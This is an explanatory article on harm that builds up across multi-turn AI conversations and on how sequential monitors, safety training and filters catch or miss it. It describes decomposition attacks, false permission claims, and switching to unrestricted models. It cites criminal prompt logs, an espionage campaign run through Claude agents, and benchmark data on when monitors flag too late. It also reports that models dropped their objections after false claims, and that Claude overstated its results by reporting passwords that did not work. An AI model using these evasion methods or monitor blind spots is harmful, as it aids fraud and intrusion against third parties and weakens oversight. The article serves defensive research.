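# What safety training and content filters miss when harm builds up over many turns, and how sequential monitoring responds

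## How harm can be spread over a conversation

Aggregate harm is harm that an AI model's answers enable together but that no single answer would enable. It arises with large language models because people use them in conversation, where each request can build on earlier answers. A user with a harmful goal can split it into requests that each look harmless, which researchers call decomposition, and then combine the answers.

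Suppose a user wants to build a cryptocurrency phishing site, a fake web page that tricks people into giving up access to their digital money. The user asks an assistant two ordinary questions about web development, and the assistant answers both. The third question also sounds like web development, but its answer gives the user the last piece needed for the site. Web developers often ask questions like the first two, so an assistant that refused them would be of little use. Even the third answer might do no harm if given to someone who had asked for nothing else.

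In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a phishing conversation that follows much the same pattern. It comes from a dataset they built for training and testing safety systems. The harm becomes complete at the third turn, where a turn is one user message and the model's answer. Two of the systems they tested on the conversation let that turn through.

### Training, filters and monitors

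Developers protect a model by combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth.

Safety training changes the model's own behaviour. A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, and at that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it further on judgements about its answers. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a second model learns from those marks to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model then produces many answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of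 answer more likely. When a prompt asks for something dangerous, the high-scoring answer is usually a refusal. In later methods, a model that applies written principles does some of the judging. Both approaches give the language model a tendency to answer some requests and decline others. It contains no list of forbidden topics for developers to read, and they have to test it to find out how it responds to requests unlike those in its training.

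A filter is a separate classifier that passes or blocks a text. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. Many filters are themselves language models trained for this one job, called guard models. Because a filter is separate from the model it protects, a developer can tighten or replace it without retraining that model, and it can block an answer the model should have refused to give. In the phishing example, a filter that checks one message or answer at a time runs several times, but each text it checks is just a piece of web development.

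A sequential monitor is also separate from the model, but it examines the trajectory, the ordered record of everything that has happened so far. This record includes messages, answers and, if the model acts as an agent that runs programs or browses the web, its tool calls and their results. After each step, the monitor decides whether the whole record warrants an alarm. When it assesses the third phishing question, it can take the first two exchanges into account.

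A monitor can miss the harm even when it sees the whole conversation. In the example from Shen and colleagues, a guard model and a general-purpose language model instructed to classify the exchange both had the full dialogue as input, and both missed the third turn. Unlike a filter, a monitor also has to judge whether the pieces now add up to something usable, which depends on what the model has revealed as well as what the user has asked. If the same three questions drew only general advice, the user would still lack the last piece. Shen and colleagues use the term "closure turn" for the first turn at which delivering the answer would give the user something usable.

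### One turn, one session, several sessions

What a defender can observe limits what any of these systems can detect. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-turn attacks, distinguishes three scopes of observation: a single turn, a session (one continuous conversation or agent run), and several sessions that the defender can link.

A defender can recognize harm from a single turn when the request or the answer is harmful by itself, such as when a user asks outright for a phishing site.

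Harm that builds up within one conversation becomes visible when the whole session is examined. The three phishing questions are one example. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) describes another, outside computer security, in which an image generator draws a story panel by panel and the narrative can be hateful even though each picture passes inspection. In the paper's experiments, judging a single prompt or image was not enough. It advises providers to keep the user's inputs in order and evaluate their accumulated meaning before generating the next picture.

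The same user could also ask the three questions in three separate conversations, or from three accounts. Each session would then contain one web-development question and no trace of the other two, so even a perfect session monitor would have nothing to detect. A defender could see the harm only by linking the sessions, which takes some evidence that they come from the same person. If the user takes the third question to another company's model, neither company has the full record.

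A defender can therefore fail by misjudging the evidence or by never having it. A better classifier helps only with the first problem.

### Persistence and disguise

People often discuss aggregate harm together with two other problems that also involve long or devious conversations.

One way to spread harm over a conversation is to persist. A user openly asks for a phishing site, is refused, and keeps insisting until the model gives in. The conversation may run to dozens of turns, but the exchange in which the model complies is plainly harmful by itself, so an output filter that checked only that exchange could in principle catch it. Li and colleagues distinguish repeating or rephrasing one malicious request from organising a goal across turns. In controlled experiments on attacks within a single conversation, they found evidence that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker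 arranged the turns than on the number of queries or the length of the conversation.

The other is disguise, where the user asks for the whole harmful thing at once but words the request to sound like something else. *TRACE* (2026), a work on evaluating hostile conversations, grades the two situations separately. One grade is for a conversation whose harmful direction has become apparent, although a helpful answer to the current turn would not itself contain anything harmful. The next grade is for a disguised request, which nobody can answer helpfully without producing harmful material. The third phishing answer doesn't fit neatly into either grade, because it completes the harm but might look harmless on its own.

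A model's good score on tests of persistence or disguise is weak evidence about how it handles decomposition. A model that refuses a forbidden request twenty times may well answer all three phishing questions the first time, because none of them resembles a request it was trained to refuse.

### Criminals' logs and an espionage campaign

Outside the laboratory, these tactics appear together. In *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published on August 4, 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied prompt logs, which are files that record a user's exchanges with an AI tool. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini leave these logs on the computers where they run. Criminals had exposed the logs Talos studied to the public through their own security mistakes, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

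Talos found that most of these users got what they wanted without sophisticated tricks. Some split risky work across several sessions and files. In the clearest case, a framework named Hephaestus divided intrusion campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective, and Talos found little or no sign of resistance from the models. Falsely claiming permission was among the most common methods. Users said they owned the target system, or were working on a hacking competition or a bug bounty (in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws), and in many cases they did not have to give proof.

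Two of the logs show how a single turn can leave out information needed to judge a request. In one, a model described a bulk-mail scheme as "phishing-adjacent". The user then claimed that the recipients were members of his own old website, and the model dropped its objection entirely, concluding that "the ethical question evaporates". Elsewhere the same user had described the address lists as other companies' audiences. In the other log, a user who wanted a tool for flooding networks with traffic first talked about testing a home network's protection. Later messages revealed a fleet of nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected more and more firmly, but it had already provided the basic tool.

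A false claim of permission differs from decomposition because the request is openly risky, and the claim only affects whether the request seems legitimate. A sequential monitor helps when something else in the record contradicts the claim, as happened in both of these logs. Otherwise, the monitor can't check the claim any better than the model could.

Some refusals in the logs did hold. Models refused to test a company's systems without written authorisation, and one refused to run an attack program against a live website. One user who met resistance switched to a model without safety restrictions and got the work done there, where the first provider's safeguards did not apply.

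The study cannot show how often splitting a task succeeds. Talos gives neither the size of its collection nor a count of refusals, and its sample consists of people who carelessly left their files exposed. In at least one case it recovered tools and instruction files but no conversation. Talos attributes the success of splitting to guardrails that evaluate each request separately. This is plausible, but Talos saw only the user's side, and a log on a criminal's computer does not show what the provider's monitors recorded or whether the provider later closed the account. Talos also could not always tell a criminal from an authorised tester. Biasini told Axios that the models have to serve people who look for vulnerabilities for a living.

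Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, detected in mid-September 2025. The company attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group's software split each attack into technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and gave them to separate Claude agents. It tracked the overall attack and collected the results across sessions. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

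It is hard to say how much of this was due to decomposition, because the report does not separate its effect from that of the false cover story. Some of the tasks on Anthropic's list, such as trying out harvested passwords, look routine only to somebody who believes the cover story, so the story presumably accounted for a good part of the effect.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. This fits the idea that a longer record shows harm that is hidden in single requests, although the report does not describe the detection system or how far the intrusions had gone by then. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations.

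Anthropic can see only the use of Claude, and its report on a campaign it caught has no information about any it missed. The report does not include how many requests Claude refused or how many attempts the group abandoned. The handful of intrusions among some 30 targets cannot replace those figures, because it measures success against the victims' defences rather than Claude's safeguards. Claude's errors also hindered the group, as it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

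### Recall and false-positive rate

The two reports are good evidence that the problem exists, but a company cannot use them to find out whether its own monitor works. For that, somebody has to run the monitor on conversations whose nature is already known, harmful and benign, and count. Suppose the result looks like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
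| Harmful conversations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign conversations | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful trajectories that the monitor flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate is the share of benign trajectories that it flags, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2 percent. Both rates count whole trajectories, so one mistaken alarm at any turn makes a long benign conversation a false positive. A low false-positive rate can still produce many mistaken alarms. In the table, 200 of the 280 alarms concern innocent users, because benign trajectories far outnumber harmful ones.

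The share of harmful conversations a method blocks and the share of benign ones it blocks mean little unless they are read together. Shen and colleagues tested a method called Intention Analysis, which has a language model state the purpose behind a conversation and then judge whether that purpose is harmful. With one model, GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked 95.5 percent of the harmful conversations no later than the turn that completed the harm. It also blocked 97.7 percent of the benign ones, so it did about as well as refusing every conversation would have.

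The benign conversations in that test were deliberately hard to classify, sharing much of their technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. But real users do have such conversations. One of the benign examples is a three-turn discussion of the sociology of drug trafficking. A guard model blocked it at the first turn, a monitor that read only the user's messages blocked it at the second, and a language model that read the whole dialogue blocked it at the third.

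Recall as defined here also doesn't measure when the alarm is raised. If a monitor had raised its alarm when the model first objected to the owner of the 2,000 televisions, that would count as a success in the table, even though the user already had the tool.

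## Deciding when a conversation has become harmful

Researchers have to define the moment an alarm should detect before they can score its timing. They now use one definition for conversations, where the danger is what the user learns, and another for agents, where the danger is what the model does.

### The closure turn

In the set-up that Shen and colleagues use, the monitor sits between the model and the user. The model writes an answer, and the monitor reads it before the user does. At turn $t$ the monitor has the questions and answers so far, the new question and the proposed answer. Together these make up its observation, $x_t$. A sufficiency test, $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$, equals 1 if the information in $x_t$ is enough for a capable actor to achieve the harmful goal $g$, and 0 if it is not. The closure turn, $t^*$, is the first turn that passes the test:

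$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

If no turn passes, the closure turn $t^*$ is infinite. This is true of every benign conversation and of any harmful one in which the user never gets enough to act on.

Because the proposed answer is part of $x_t$, the closure turn depends on the model as well as the user. If the proposed answer to the third phishing question contains working detail, the conversation closes at turn 3. If it contains only general guidance, the conversation might close at turn 5, if the user finds a question that draws out the missing detail, or it might never close. A monitor that read only the user's messages would have the same input at turn 3 in both cases and would have to treat them alike. Shen and colleagues therefore argue for response-aware monitors, which also read the proposed answer.

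In the conversation that closes at turn 3, a block at turn 1 or 2 is early, because the user doesn't yet have enough to do harm. A block at turn 3 is timely, and a later one is late. A monitor that never blocks has missed the harm. Shen and colleagues count late blocks and misses together as safety breaches, because the user has the last piece either way. Their dataset couldn't distinguish the two anyway, because each harmful conversation in it ends at the closure turn.

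They score early blocks on three scales. The strictest gives no credit, the second gives the turn of the block divided by the closure turn, and the third gives the square of that fraction. A block at turn 2 of the phishing conversation therefore scores 0, 0.67 or 0.44. Choosing a scale means deciding how much the withheld answers were worth to the user, which will differ between a homework helper and a chemistry assistant.

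### The harm window

An agent can do harm without telling its user anything. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, therefore locate the harm in the agent's own messages. They number every message in a trajectory, including tool calls and tool results, and mark three points:

- The evidence onset, $E$, is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful.
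- The goal onset, $O$, is the first message in which it commits to the harmful goal itself.
- The execution onset, $O_{\text{exec}}$, is the first tool call at or after $O$, or $O$ itself if no tool call follows.

It follows that $E \le O \le O_{\text{exec}}$. The harm window runs from $E$ to $O_{\text{exec}}$, and a monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within that window.

Their worked example also involves phishing. A user who wants a company's financial data gives an agent a series of small tasks, with unrelated harmless ones mixed in. The trajectory has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

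| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Announces a search for public information about the company | Early |
| 14 | Drafts the phishing email | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it to employees ($E$) | Timely |
| 32 | Sends it | Timely |
| 51 | Logs in to the company's portal as an employee | Timely |
| 67 | Commits to mailing the financial data to the attacker ($O$) | Timely |
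| 68 | Makes the tool call that mails it ($O_{\text{exec}}$) | Timely |
| 71 | Reports that the work is done | Late |
| None | | Missed |

This window is 44 messages wide, compared with a median of 10 for decomposition attacks in the benchmark. In the three-turn conversation about the phishing site, the window would be a single message. The third answer is both the first and the last harmful thing the model does, so the two definitions give the same moment.

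The sufficiency test and the harm window can give different results for the email drafted at message 14. Pramod and colleagues do not count the draft as harmful because, they reason, it hurts nobody unless it is sent. But the user could copy it and send it himself. If the goal were only to obtain a phishing email, the conversation would pass the sufficiency test at message 14, before the harm window opens. A developer whose agent also hands finished work to its users needs to watch for both the conversation passing the test and the window opening.

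A flag that counts as timely can also come after a lot of damage. By message 67, the phishing emails have gone out, employees have replied with their passwords, and the agent has used one to log in. A flag at that point protects only the financial data, yet it gets the same credit as a flag at message 25.

### Perfect recall and no credit for timing

A monitor could flag every harmful trajectory at its last message, perhaps by recognising the agent's closing report, and never flag a benign one. It would have 100 percent recall and a false-positive rate of zero, but its timing score would be zero because every flag would fall after the window. It could help an investigator, but it would not have stopped any of the harm. A monitor that flagged every harmful trajectory at message 1 would have the same recall and timing score.

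Pramod and colleagues expose such cases by splitting recall into early, timely and late flags. One monitor they tested flagged 94 percent of harmful decomposition trajectories, but its first flag fell inside the window in only 4 percent and came early in 89 percent. Part of the gap arises because the window is defined to open only on a message from the agent, and this monitor often flagged the user's request just before it. In the worked example, that request would be message 24, where the user tells the agent to send the email. Stopping there would prevent everything that stopping at message 25 would. When the researchers moved such flags to the agent's next message, the share inside the window rose to 16 percent.

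A monitor can also have high recall but poor timing when a coding agent goes rogue without a malicious user. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures how often, among the trajectories a monitor detects, the alert comes within a fixed number of steps after the agent departs from its proper task. A guardrail made of 847 pattern-matching rules had a recall of 86 percent, but its timing was statistically indistinguishable from chance. The measure has to be read beside recall, because a monitor that caught one in a hundred harmful trajectories promptly and missed the rest would get a perfect score. The share of all harmful trajectories flagged inside the harm window does not have this problem.

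Researchers disagree about whether an early flag is a failure. *StepSafe* (2026) counts an attack as successful unless the monitor intervenes at or before the harmful step, so an alarm at the very start counts as prevention. The paper separately reports the distance between the alarm and the harmful step. It doesn't use a window, partly because its trajectories are short, with few agent actions before the harm. The choice matters more in a long task. At message 1 of the phishing trajectory, for example, the agent has only announced a search for a company's public web pages, which it might also do for a job applicant.

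Most early flags in the Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues are easier to defend. The researchers examined 21 of them, all raised more than one message before the window. Eighteen fell on preparation that the labelling rules exclude, such as drafting the phishing message or searching for a target's passwords. Two fell on steps that were already harmful, where the label was late. Only one was plainly a mistake. The thresholds limited alarms on benign trajectories to 10 percent, so these flags did not come from a monitor that flagged everything. A low timing score is therefore much less worrying when it comes mostly from early flags than when it comes from late ones.

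### Sufficient for whom?

An experienced criminal needs fewer pieces of information than a novice, so the conversation closes sooner if the sufficiency test assumes a capable actor, and the monitor has to act sooner. A test that assumes a novice lets the model keep answering until it has filled in steps that an expert would have supplied alone. Shen and colleagues assume a capable actor but do not specify how capable, and they acknowledge that the closure turn can shift with the attacker's prior knowledge. The language model that applied the test was instructed to assess whether "someone could use this information to cause harm", but the instructions do not specify how skilled that person is either.

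The test becomes meaningless if the assumed actor is already fully capable. A person who has built ten phishing sites needs nothing from the model, so any conversation is sufficient for him. The test only works if the actor lacks something he needs. A developer could, for example, specify a person who can build an ordinary website but has never built a fraudulent one, and use that person as the standard for every label.

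The test also doesn't account for what the user could find with a web search. If the information in the conversation is enough, the conversation has closed, even if a public tutorial contains the same thing. Blocking the answer would then do little more than inconvenience a malicious user. One could instead compare what the user can do after the conversation with what they could have done using a search engine. That would be closer to what a developer cares about, but labeling would take far more work because somebody would have to run the searches. An answer can still be harmful when every fact in it is public, because choosing the right facts and fitting them together may be most of the help the user needs.

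The harm window largely avoids both difficulties because it depends on what the agent does. A phishing email sent by an agent can expose its recipient's password no matter how skilled the user is or how many phishing guides exist.

### How reliable are the labels?

Language models produced most of the labels behind these measurements. For the conversations, a model that had been told the harmful goal graded answers on a four-step scale from refusal to full success. Shen and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check that the conversation was sufficient at the marked turn and insufficient one turn earlier. They resolved the inconsistencies it found but do not report how many. They describe the labels as empirical estimates that could change with the choice of judge.

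Pramod and colleagues published more about their labels, and the results are mixed. They took the goal onset, the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable, from an existing dataset, DecomposedHarm. In roughly 17 percent of trajectories, this mark comes too late, at a repeat of a damaging action instead of its first occurrence. The evidence onset was meant to correct for this. Claude Opus 5 chose it by reading each trajectory without seeing the harmful goal or the existing mark. It was instructed to find the earliest announced action that would itself cause damage, unauthorised access or an irreversible outcome.

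A separate instance of Claude Opus 5 rated 40 of the trajectories again and chose the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another developer, chose the same message in 27 (67.5 percent). The GPT-5.6 Sol result is better evidence about the definition, because the Opus result mainly shows that one model is consistent with itself. With only 40 cases, though, the true rate of agreement between the two models could plausibly lie between about 50 and 80 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol came within one announcement of the original label in 30 cases, so near misses explain little of the disagreement. The two models mostly differed over whether an action was concretely harmful at all.

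The labels also changed between an earlier round of labelling and the blind rating. Of the 548 trajectories with an evidence onset from the earlier round, only 212 kept it. In 294 the onset moved, typically to three messages later, which is a large shift when the median window is 10 messages wide. The remaining 42 had no concretely harmful action according to the blind rating.

The windows may also be wider than in real use. The model that wrote the agent's side of the trajectories had access to the final goal, and it sometimes acted on that goal before the user's requests called for it. This makes the evidence onset earlier but doesn't change the inherited goal onset.

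Comparisons between monitors are more reliable than the scores themselves. When the researchers opened the window four messages earlier, the share of timely flags rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared, but the ranking stayed the same. A developer can use such a benchmark to choose between two monitors, but a timely rate of 40 percent is not a forecast of how often the monitor will act in time.

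### Judging intent or judging sufficiency

A monitor could avoid the question of closure by judging the user's intent instead. *TRACE* grades conversations largely this way. It gives a conversation the top grade once the turns together leave no real doubt that the user intends harm, whether or not the current answer would complete anything. The grade does not rise just because a topic is sensitive, or fall because a request is framed as academic or fictional.

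One reason to judge intent is that it leaves more margin for error. A monitor that waits until the user has enough information to cause harm, and is wrong by one turn, has let the last piece through, while a monitor that recognises the purpose at turn 2 has time to wait before intervening. Judging intent also takes less expertise, since it is easier to tell that someone wants to make a poison than to tell which answer would let them succeed. And it can catch a user who collects most of the pieces from one model and gets the last from somewhere else. A monitor that judged only whether the conversation contained enough to cause harm would correctly not raise an alarm in that case, even though the model had supplied nearly everything.

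The first argument for sufficiency is that people can ask harmful-sounding questions for harmless purposes. In the benign conversation about drug trafficking that three safety systems blocked, the last question was about blind spots in border enforcement. Either a sociologist or a smuggler could ask that, so the judgment should depend on whether the answer would be of any practical use to the smuggler.

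Refusals raise the same issue. Pramod and colleagues made copies of harmful trajectories in which the agent refuses at the point where it originally began to do harm. They count any flag on these copies as a false positive because the agent never acts. When instructed to rate the overall intention of the tasks, the monitor gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8 or more out of 10 with nine of the ten models they tried. The monitor was right about intent, since the user did have a harmful purpose, but the alarm prevented nothing and would have taken a reviewer's time. It might still be useful if the developer wants to know which users keep trying.

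*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some datasets label a conversation as positive if the user showed malicious intent at any point, while others do so only if the model produced forbidden content. The same monitor can therefore get different scores on the same conversations, depending on which rule the labellers followed.

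Sufficiency cannot replace intent altogether, because the test needs a goal. The judge has the user's goal during labelling, but a deployed monitor has to infer it from the conversation. Shen and colleagues gave every conversation that began from a benign request an infinite closure turn, without testing whether its answers would also have been enough for some harmful purpose. Two identical conversations could therefore carry opposite labels, and no monitor could classify both correctly.

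Their phishing example makes the inference look easier than it often is. The user openly mentions a phishing website in the third question, so the purpose becomes clear in the same turn that the answer becomes sufficient for a fraudulent site. If that question had sounded like ordinary web development, the monitor would have had little evidence of a harmful goal, and an honest developer might have needed the same answer.

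## What safety training catches and misses

An honest developer and a fraudster can ask the same question on the third turn of a conversation. A model without a monitor has to rely on tendencies it learned in training to answer both, and the mathematics of that training shows which kinds of aggregate harm training can address.

### The RLHF objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

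$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is the input: the whole conversation so far, ending with the user's latest message.
- $D$ is the collection of inputs that the developer trains on, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average.
- $y$ is an answer, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives it. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers, which training changes.
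- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, the score from the second model that learned people's preferences.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this stage.
- $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities have moved. It is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the new model's answers, and it is zero if nothing has changed.
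- $\beta$ sets the price of that movement.

Without the KL penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. With it, the best achievable model has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Suppose the old model was equally likely to answer a web-development question or refuse it, the answer scores 2 points more than the refusal, and $\beta$ is 1. The odds of answering rise by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, which raises the probability from 50 to 88 percent. If the user asks for a phishing site instead, the refusal gets the higher score, so the harmful answer becomes unlikely, but its probability does not reach zero.

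### Three harmless answers

Suppose that answers A, B and C in the phishing conversation together do 9 units of harm, but that any one or two of them do none. The developer wants the penalties in the reward to add up to the harm.

If the reward model scores each answer using only that answer and its question, the penalties are three fixed numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. No pair of answers does any harm, so $a+b$, $a+c$ and $b+c$ must all equal 0. Adding the three equations gives $2(a+b+c)=0$, so any penalties that satisfy them add up to 0 for all three answers together, when the total should be 9.

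The developer can still penalise the full set, but only by penalising harmless answers too:

| Answers given | Harm | Penalty if C carries it all | Penalty if all three share it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A and C | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| B and C | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| A, B and C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Under either scheme the model learns to refuse people who were only building a website.

The difficulty disappears if the rater sees the history, because the penalty for C can then be 9 when A and B are already in the conversation and 0 when they are not. The RLHF objective already allows this, since $x$ is the whole conversation. The limit to judging single answers comes from the developer's choice to show raters one exchange at a time, not from RLHF itself.

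Even a rater who sees the history has to read the earlier turns closely, and know something about both web development and phishing, to notice that the three answers add up to a working fraud. A rater who skims those turns and then compares two versions of C will probably prefer the more complete one.

### What better ratings cannot change

Even if every rater were an expert who read everything, the model's answer probabilities would still depend only on its parameters $\theta$ and the input $x$. Neither contains the user's other sessions, so if the user asks the third question in a series in a new session, the model must treat it exactly as if a stranger had asked. Some products add notes from earlier sessions to $x$, but a second account starts without those notes. A model can therefore refuse a whole question and still answer all its parts when they are asked in separate sessions.

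The same reasoning applies to an honest developer who asks all three questions in one session. If the developer and the fraudster use the same words, $x$ is the same, and the model is equally likely to refuse either of them. Training can make the model refuse more or less often, but it can't make it treat the two users differently. How often it should refuse depends on how rare fraudsters are among the people who send that conversation.

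These limits would remain even with unlimited data and perfect raters. They also apply to a monitor that receives only the same text, but a provider can give a monitor other evidence, such as account records.

### What the training data leave out

Many other failures come from the training set $D$. The objective is an average over the conversations in $D$, so kinds of conversation missing from $D$ have no effect on it. Much safety data pairs an openly harmful request with a good answer and a bad one. A model trained on such data may behave sensibly in a long conversation that looks harmless, but the training score doesn't measure whether it will.

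The paper on *TRACE*, a training method separate from the grading scheme of that name, proves that two models can behave identically on every training input, and so get equal training scores, even if one answers safely at every turn in conversations outside the training set and the other answers unsafely at every turn. The proof covers any method that learns from a finite set of inputs, including *TRACE* itself.

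Small failure rates accumulate over many turns. If the chance of an unsafe answer is at least $p$ at each turn until the first failure, the chance of at least one failure in $T$ turns is at least $1-(1-p)^T$. For example, a 2 percent chance per turn gives at least a 33 percent chance over 20 turns. This calculation applies to persistent attempts to get a single unsafe answer. Answers can also add up to harm without any of them counting as unsafe, unless the definition of "unsafe" takes earlier answers into account.

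*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compares multi-turn conversations with automatically generated single-turn attacks on the same harmful goals. The multi-turn advantage grows with the number of turns. In the five categories where single-turn attacks did worst, pursuing the same goals over six turns raised success by up to 44.8 percent. That figure is close to a worst case. Those categories had the most room for an increase, and the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful attack needed, so it contains conversations already known to work.

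### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared 15 closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's service. Both researchers work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits if buyers conclude that models need more protection.

The tests used 30,090 single-turn prompts, 2,006 for each model, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. The models ran without the extra instructions and content filters of a finished product, so the results reflect training more than deployed safeguards. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For four of the Claude models, the single-turn column shows the range for the whole Claude group.

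| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2–3.6 | 16.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2–3.6 | 13.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2–3.6 | 13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2–3.6 | 13.0 |
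| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

The two smaller GPT-5.4 models, Nano and Mini, had multi-turn rates of 12.6 and 12.2 percent, about half the rate of the full GPT-5.4. Differences among the models with rates between 11 and 16 percent mean little, because each model faced only about 100 conversations, with several attacks in each, and attacks within one conversation are unlikely to be independent.

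GPT-5.4 ranks far above Nova 2 Lite in single-turn testing but below it in multi-turn testing. All three Amazon Nova models did better in multi-turn testing than in single-turn testing, by 26 to 35 percentage points.

If the two columns measure the same thing, more turns should not make success less likely, because an attacker who can adapt over several turns can always open with the best single-turn prompt. The two test sets must have differed in their content or in how attempts were counted. The team had picked many of the single-turn prompts because they tended to succeed, which may explain part of the Nova results. The same difference between the sets could also account for some of GPT-5.4's ninefold rise, so the table does not show how much longer conversations alone raise the success rate.

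The two Grok rows make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the reasoning setting, which determines whether the model works through intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning on, the multi-turn rate fell from 88.3 to 43.5 percent, a larger drop than in the single-turn tests. Perhaps the model used the extra steps to look back over the conversation, though Cisco did not test the cause. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, no public benchmark or model card that the researchers reviewed showed this kind of variation. A company that deploys a model therefore has to test it in the configuration it will use.

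None of these rates isolates aggregate harm. The multi-turn attacks belonged mainly to five families: role-play, ambiguous context, rewording after a refusal, gradual escalation, and splitting up information. Averaged over the models, success ranged from 20.0 percent for gradual escalation to 29.9 percent for role-play, with splitting up information in between. Even the rate for splitting up information doesn't isolate aggregate harm, because Cisco counted any attack that reached its objective as successful, whether or not each answer looked harmless alone. A high rate in the table shows that multi-turn attacks work against a model, but they could work mostly through persistence.

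### Where refusals hold

The single-turn column is also the best evidence here of what safety training does well. The Claude models and the two larger GPT-5 models resisted at least 95 percent of prompts designed to get past them. A user who openly asks for a phishing site is even less likely to succeed. Training therefore stops people who lack the patience or skill to try anything else, and it forces everyone else to use a harder method.

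Training can also lead a model to refuse late in a session, once the user's goal has become plain. In the Talos logs, the model's objections grew firmer as the user revealed his fleet of televisions. OpenAI explicitly aims for this behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper on its newer training method, describes a policy under which the model should stop helping a user who clearly states a harmful purpose, even if the information requested would otherwise be acceptable. The model can make this judgement about the whole conversation without a separate monitor.

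This kind of refusal helps most when the user reveals the goal before getting the last piece. But a careful user never has to reveal it, because the model can answer the questions without knowing the goal.

### Deliberative alignment

One response to these gaps is to teach the model to reason about the rules as it answers. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment to do this and used it for its o1 and o3 models. Yuan and colleagues explain the two-stage procedure.

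One method of safety training has two stages. In the first, the developer gives a reasoning model a written safety policy and a user's request, and tells it to consult the policy before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and then its answer. Another model, which also has the policy, discards the unsafe examples. The developer then trains the model on the remaining examples with the policy removed from the input, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correctly complying or refusing.

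The method gives a model a chance to consider its answers together, as the three-answer example requires. Before answering the third phishing question, the model could list what it has already explained and work out what the new answer would complete. It will learn to do this only if the policy includes this step and the training conversations require it.

The published example from o3 shows that a refusal can still depend heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues gave it two versions of the same technical question about igniting fireworks material. It fully answered the neutrally worded version, which its reasoning treated as a design calculation, but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. A model that reasons about apparent intent can conclude that it should answer when harmful intent isn't visible, which is usually the case in decomposition.

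### Safe completions

OpenAI built its next method, used for GPT-5, on deliberative alignment. The main test is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than whether the user seems to want something forbidden. A model can then give general information on a sensitive topic while withholding actionable detail.

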